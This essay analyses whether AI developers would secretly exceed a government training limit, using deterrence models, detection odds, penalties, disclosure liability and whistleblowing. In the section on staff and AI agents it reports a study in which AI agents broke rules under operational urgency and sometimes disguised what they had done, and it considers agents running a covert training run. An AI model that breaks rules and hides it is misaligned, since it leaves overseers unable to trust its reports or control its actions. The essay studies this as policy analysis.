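The critics' argument explains why a leading company might want a limit, but it is little help in predicting whether the company would obey one. A freeze would benefit a leader only while its rivals were frozen too, and the leader would gain more by secretly continuing to train. A company that sincerely feared the technology would have the same incentive if it suspected its rivals of cheating. Public support for a limit therefore doesn't show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

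SpaceX endorsed the potential pause while it was defending the Southaven turbines in court. According to Gizmodo, it had disclosed in the papers for its June share sale that it was investing nearly $3 billion in gas turbines for AI data centres. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because waiting for a permit at Southaven would have delayed xAI but not its competitors, whereas a pause would delay them all. The White House accord, which the companies signed at the end of September, did not include a pause.

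## Whether an AI developer would train covertly: the argument premise by premise

Suppose a government did set a binding limit on training, with a regulator to enforce it and a penalty for exceeding it. A developer could obey, openly defy the limit, or exceed it in secret. The argument for expecting covert training has six premises:

1. The forbidden run is worth more to the developer than the best lawful use of the same chips and staff.
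2. The developer's leaders expect the regulator to find out late or never.
3. The penalty is too small to outweigh the gain, or success would put the company beyond punishment.
4. The leaders think the lawful route has failed, because rivals are cheating or because the company can't otherwise deliver what it promised.
5. Enough employees take part and stay silent.
6. A justification is at hand, such as the belief that the world is safer if this developer stays ahead.

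The evidence comes from developers' finances and stated plans, and from measurements of their progress.

### What the forbidden run is worth

Chips that are training a model can't serve customers, which matters to a company short of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating its compute needs. A slightly better chatbot might not earn back the sales lost while training it.

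The training run could be worth far more if the new model can do AI research and so speed up work on its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company treats this process as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it.

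METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. If so, AI by itself had raised the pace to

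1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old one. METR stressed that this was a guess. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that. Relying largely on METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

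Google was more sceptical in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements could both be true if AI speeds up coding and debugging but slower steps limit the overall pace.

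A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the sceptics. It asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Premise 1 can hold even if the optimistic forecasts about self-improvement are probably wrong. If leaders think a forbidden run has a one in ten chance of adding $2 trillion to the company's value, its expected value to them is $200 billion before costs.

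A more serious objection is that competitors could soon copy the result. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organization RAND, that once one developer has shown something is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, now scores about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The magazine Palladium points out that a firm using such a model avoids training costs and can undercut the developers that paid to train their own. A forbidden run might therefore give a developer only a few months' lead.

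But copying would be slower under a binding limit. Rivals that obeyed the limit could not repeat the training run. They would have to wait until better methods brought the same ability below the limit, and they would learn little from a model they had never seen. Even a lead of a few months might be enough to secure a lasting advantage. Another RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a company uses an early lead to deploy its AI widely, reinvests the proceeds and widens the gap until others can't catch up.

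Premise 1 fails if compute above the limit adds little, or if lawful methods improve so quickly that the advantage disappears before the company can use it.

### Early and late detection

A regulator that discovers a run before it ends can stop it, leaving the company with a bill and no model. A regulator that discovers it two years later can only punish the company for something it has already used. Let q be the probability of discovery before the run ends, and r the probability of discovery afterwards if nobody has noticed by then. The violation pays on average when

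(1 − q) × G > [q + (1 − q) × r] × F.

Suppose a violation would gain a company $9 billion, with a one in three chance of discovery and a $20 billion penalty if discovered. If discovery always comes after the run, the company expects to gain $9 billion and lose $6.7 billion, so it goes ahead. If discovery always comes during the run, the expected gain falls to $6 billion, which is less than the expected penalty.

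A large training run needs a data centre, which is hard to hide. Campaigners and journalists counted xAI's turbines from the air, for example. But aerial photographs don't show what the chips inside are computing, and a big developer has lawful work for all of its chips. An unexpectedly good model would not prove a violation either. If METR is right that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, a sudden improvement can come from better methods alone.

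Outsiders can learn much more from inside a company. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a developer can open its internal data to evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to embed evaluators. An evaluator who could see how the company used its chips would make a long secret training run much riskier. But METR was there by invitation, and a company planning a violation could withdraw or limit that access. Premise 2 becomes hard to defend once a regulator can check the records, chips and staff without the company's permission.

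Leaders may also underestimate the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups. Even an effective inspectorate might do little to deter such founders if nobody has yet seen it catch anyone.

### Whether a developer could pay, and whether anyone would make it

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, but many start-ups plausibly could not, because they owned mainly algorithms and know-how and depended on employees who were free to leave. Trout was less sure about Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, because it might have been able to raise the money from investors.

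Those figures are badly out of date for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, more than six times the liability in Trout's test. Smaller developers may still be judgment-proof against a liability of that size.

For deterrence, the relevant limit is what a company's owners could lose, which can far exceed its cash. Take the harshest case, in which a company that is caught loses everything, including the gain. If it is worth W when it obeys, breaking the rule pays on average when

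(1 − p) × (W + G) > W, or p < G / (W + G).

If a company worth $1.75 trillion stood to gain $200 billion by training covertly, the chance of being caught would have to be about 10 percent to deter it. Below that, the company is judgment-proof, meaning that even a penalty equal to its entire value would not deter it. If the gain were $20 billion, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because insurers generally refuse to cover wilful offences and may not have enough money to cover even accidents. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

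Governments may also hesitate to ruin a company they depend on. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the government could lose power to protect national security if one AI provider becomes too big to fail. Anthropic has also promised suppliers enormous sums for computing, and defaulting on some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others, so the damage from a ruinous fine would spread well beyond its shareholders. If leaders think a successful training run has an even chance of making the company too important to punish, the effective probability of punishment falls by half. The regulator in the example would then have to catch 20 percent of violators to deter as much as catching 10 percent otherwise would.

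The Department of Justice's support for xAI over its turbines lends this hope some support, but Anthropic's experience is evidence against it, because having some of the world's best models did not protect the company from its own government. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

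### A worked example of the fine

A fine can also be too large if companies are free to stay outside the system that imposes it. An amateur modeller, who has no formal training in game theory, illustrated this with a simple calculation posted online in August 2026. A developer can join an agreement and obey it, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. The payoffs are

obey = V − C − h × F

cheat = V + G − H − p × F

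stay out = 0,

where V is the value of membership, C the cost of obeying, G the extra gain from cheating and H the cost of hiding it. A cheat pays the fine F with probability p. An honest company pays it by mistake with probability h. Obeying beats cheating when

F > (G + C − H) / (p − h),

and beats staying out when

F < (V − C) / h.

The modeller's starting values are V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p = 0.50 and h = 0.06. The monetary values could be in billions of euros or any other unit. The table shows how the range of workable fines changes with the starting values.

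| Change from the starting values | Fine must exceed | Fine must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Chance of catching a cheat halved to 0.25 | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Gain from cheating doubled to 0.70 | 1.82 | 4.67 |
| Chance of punishing an honest company halved to 0.03 | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| Gain from cheating raised to 2.00 | 4.77 | 4.67 (no fine works) |

Once the gain from cheating exceeds about 1.95, any fine large enough to stop it drives honest companies away. If the chance of catching a cheat is halved, that threshold falls to about 0.79. Better detection helps deter cheating without discouraging anyone from joining.

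The values are invented, and the upper limit applies only where a company can stay out, for example by moving to a country that has not joined. A national law gives companies already in the country less choice. The model also assumes that companies can pay any fine, but a developer with assets of only 2 units could not pay the fine of at least 2.37 needed to deter it in the second row. Finally, the model treats the gain from cheating as fixed, whereas in the two-firm game it depends on what the rival does.

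Ordinary rules are easier to enforce than a training limit because obeying them costs less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data protection in which compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a violation risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage of 1 billion. The company should therefore comply if the chance of a breach that leads to punishment is above 2.9 percent. A training limit can require a developer to give up something worth far more than the cost of data security, so it needs a much heavier penalty or much better detection.

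### When the lawful route seems to have failed

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus.

A binding limit would answer Kaplan's objection by stopping the competitors too. The objection would apply again only if leaders suspected that rivals were cheating. They might suspect this on thin evidence, as Meta's staff seem to have done when they heard rumours about the pirated books other developers were using. Reliable inspection of every developer would remove this reason to cheat, though it would not stop cheating in a prisoner's dilemma.

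The other reason a company might think the lawful route has failed is that it has promised more than it can deliver within the limit. The limit might reduce the pressure to keep such promises, because a chief executive who misses a target under a law that binds every competitor has an excuse that investors can verify. Volkswagen's managers couldn't use that excuse, since a rival had built a diesel that mostly complied. Even with the excuse, though, an AI developer would still have large bills to pay.

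### Effects of a stock listing

Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. A limit that made the company's next models less attractive could cut its revenue without reducing those payments.

Since November 2026, Anthropic has also had to satisfy stock market investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, yet Mowshowitz described this as "not good growth". When investors expect such growth, even an excellent quarter can fall short of their expectations, much as Mishina and colleagues suggested for successful manufacturers. Mills reports that critics worry the pressure to build better models than competitors will increasingly conflict with safety.

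Anthropic's ownership rules limit this pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Outside investors therefore can't easily replace managers who accept slower growth. But they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who own stock.

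Being publicly listed also makes secrecy riskier. A listed company has to publish regular accounts of its business and risks, and hiding a large illegal project could make them false. Besides the criminal penalties for false filings, American law lets investors who bought shares on a materially false prospectus sue the company for their losses, up to the offering price. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. A company that raised $80 billion while hiding a forbidden training run could owe them up to that amount, far more than the fines in any current AI law.

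The fall in the share price could be larger still. The 25 percent loss that Dyck and colleagues used for exposed frauds would come to about $440 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. That loss would deter a violation worth $20 billion to the company if the chance of exposure were above 5 percent, but would deter one worth $200 billion only if the chance were above 45 percent. A company known for safety might lose more than most. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects AI failures to bring legal liability, stricter regulation and damage to business customers' trust. But investors might forgive a violation that had produced the world's best model.

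For an ordinary violation, disclosure liability probably outweighs the extra pressure to grow. The reverse could be true for a company about to miss its payments, because its shareholders would have less to lose.

### Staff and AI agents

A secret needs everyone who knows it to keep quiet. If each of n people independently has a probability r of reporting the violation, the chance that nobody does is

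(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing the program (r), it stays secret 82 percent of the time among 20 people, 37 percent among 100 and 5 percent among 300. This formula assumes that employees act independently, but one person's silence encourages another's, so large groups keep secrets more often than it predicts.

Many AI researchers seem willing to speak up, as the open letter on slowing automated AI development showed. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, publicly warned about future self-improving systems shortly before the company's listing, although he rated the risk from current models as low. According to the website The State of AI, when a lab recruits people worried about extinction, they will sometimes act on that worry. But signing a letter or voicing a general concern is much safer than exposing an employer's crime, and retaliation was common in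 the whistleblowing cases that Beri and Baker studied.

A stock listing could make reporting covert training more attractive to employees. If the training made the company's filings false, an employee who reported it might qualify for a reward from the US Securities and Exchange Commission of 10 to 30 percent of the fine, which would be $2.5 million to $7.5 million on a $25 million fine. Employees with valuable shares could still lose more than that by exposing their company.

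Automation may weaken the objection from staff by reducing the number of people involved. Nolan reports that Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. If AI agents could manage most of a training run, a handful of people might be enough. Google's October finding that humans remain involved suggests developers can't yet automate that much of the work.

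AI agents might also refuse to take part, but current evidence gives little reason to rely on that. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how well agents follow rules in business settings. Operational urgency led every model tested to break rules, and most models occasionally disguised what they had done. Adding a small fine to a firm instruction made them less likely to comply, perhaps because the fine looked like a price for breaking the rule. These results don't show how an agent would respond to an order to break a law on AI training, and a developer could presumably train its agents to be more obedient to the law or to the company.

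Premise 5 fails if a covert training run needs many people and they can report it safely and be well paid for doing so. As AI agents take over the work, fewer people will be in a position to report it, so a regulator will have to rely more on records.

### The safer-developer justification

Some AI companies already justify building technology they consider dangerous by arguing that others will build it anyway, so careful developers should stay at the frontier. Under a training limit, the same reasoning would be that a careless rival is probably cheating and the world will be safer if the careful company stays ahead, so the careful company must cheat too. In Sykes and Matza's terms, a company that reasoned this way would be appealing to a higher loyalty and claiming it had no choice. Honest managers at Anthropic could treat its legal purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term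 benefit of humanity", as a reason to obey a limit, but dishonest managers could use it as an excuse to break one.

The excuse has weaknesses that staff would probably notice. It depends on the rival cheating, which good inspections could disprove. A company that warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" can't easily claim that nobody could get hurt. If leaders believe a rival is breaking the limit, they can report it, and keeping their own violation secret instead would suggest that they want the advantage.

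Premise 6 matters mainly because it makes premise 5 more likely. An executive who feels no guilt doesn't need a justification, but some of the engineers the executive relies on will. Premise 6 would be false at a company where nobody believed the justification, perhaps because outsiders had checked the rivals and published the results.

### Necessary premises and sufficient combinations

Premise 1 is necessary if "worth more" includes the run's value to the managers who decide. If the premise were false, they would have no reason to break the limit. Premise 2 is necessary because the violation is covert. Leaders who expected the regulator to find out immediately would gain nothing by hiding the run, so they would either obey the limit or defy it openly. Premise 5 is necessary as long as a training run needs more than a few willing people.

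If the company's leaders are certain that nobody will find out, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and the argument doesn't need premise 3. It needs the premise if they see a real chance of discovery, because a company that weighs the gains against the risks will then go ahead only if the penalty is too small to deter it or is unlikely to be imposed. Premises 4 and 6 are not strictly necessary, since a company could cheat for profit even if its rivals obeyed the rules and its investors were content.

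For a company that maximizes expected value, premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are together sufficient. For a company under strain, premises 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 might be enough even when the penalty would deter a company that maximizes expected value, because people trying to rescue a promised result may never calculate the expected value. These premises make covert training more likely but don't guarantee it, since most of the students with goals they couldn't reach still reported their results honestly.

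Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities would give a misleading estimate of the overall risk because the premises may not be independent. If premises 1, 2 and 5 each had a 50 percent chance of being true and were independent, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5 percent. If they were always true or false together, it would be 50 percent. A huge prize can link them by making leaders more optimistic about secrecy and giving employees more valuable shares to protect.

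### A leader and a laggard

The formula for total loss gives very different results for an industry leader and a company far behind. In this table, the leader has Anthropic's first-day value and the laggard is a hypothetical company worth $50 billion.

| Company | Value if it obeys | Gain from the forbidden run | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1,750 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
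| Laggard, same gain | $50 billion | $200 billion | 80% |
| Laggard, a tenth of the gain | $50 billion | $20 billion | 29% |

The laggard is harder to deter, even with much less to gain, because it has less to lose. If it is privately owned, it also files fewer public accounts and has fewer investors who could sue. A limit that held every developer at its current position would keep the laggard in last place, giving it a reason to think it cannot catch up lawfully.

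But the laggard may lack the chips for a forbidden run, and it can lawfully copy the leader instead. Under a fixed limit on compute, it could train up to the same limit as the leader, using methods the leader has already demonstrated. The leader's advantage would shrink while it still owed its suppliers for the computing it had ordered. The leader also has more staff who might reveal a secret run, but it has more lawful activity to hide one in and more reason to hope that the government can't do without it.

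At the rate of improvement cited in the law review article on compute thresholds, a capability that needed a $1 billion training run would cost about $60 million to reproduce three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Sytsma's model implies that as costs fall, more actors will find a dangerous capability worth acquiring, and enforcement may eventually become too expensive to sustain. Sytsma concludes that controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

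A leader could discourage a laggard from cheating by offering it some technology in return for restraint. In the model in *IAEA Solution* (2022), whether such a bargain can work depends on the gap between the two, which under some conditions must be neither too small nor too large. The leading developers are now close together. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the front than it had been since February. A bargain between these companies would have to survive frequent changes in which of them had technology to share.
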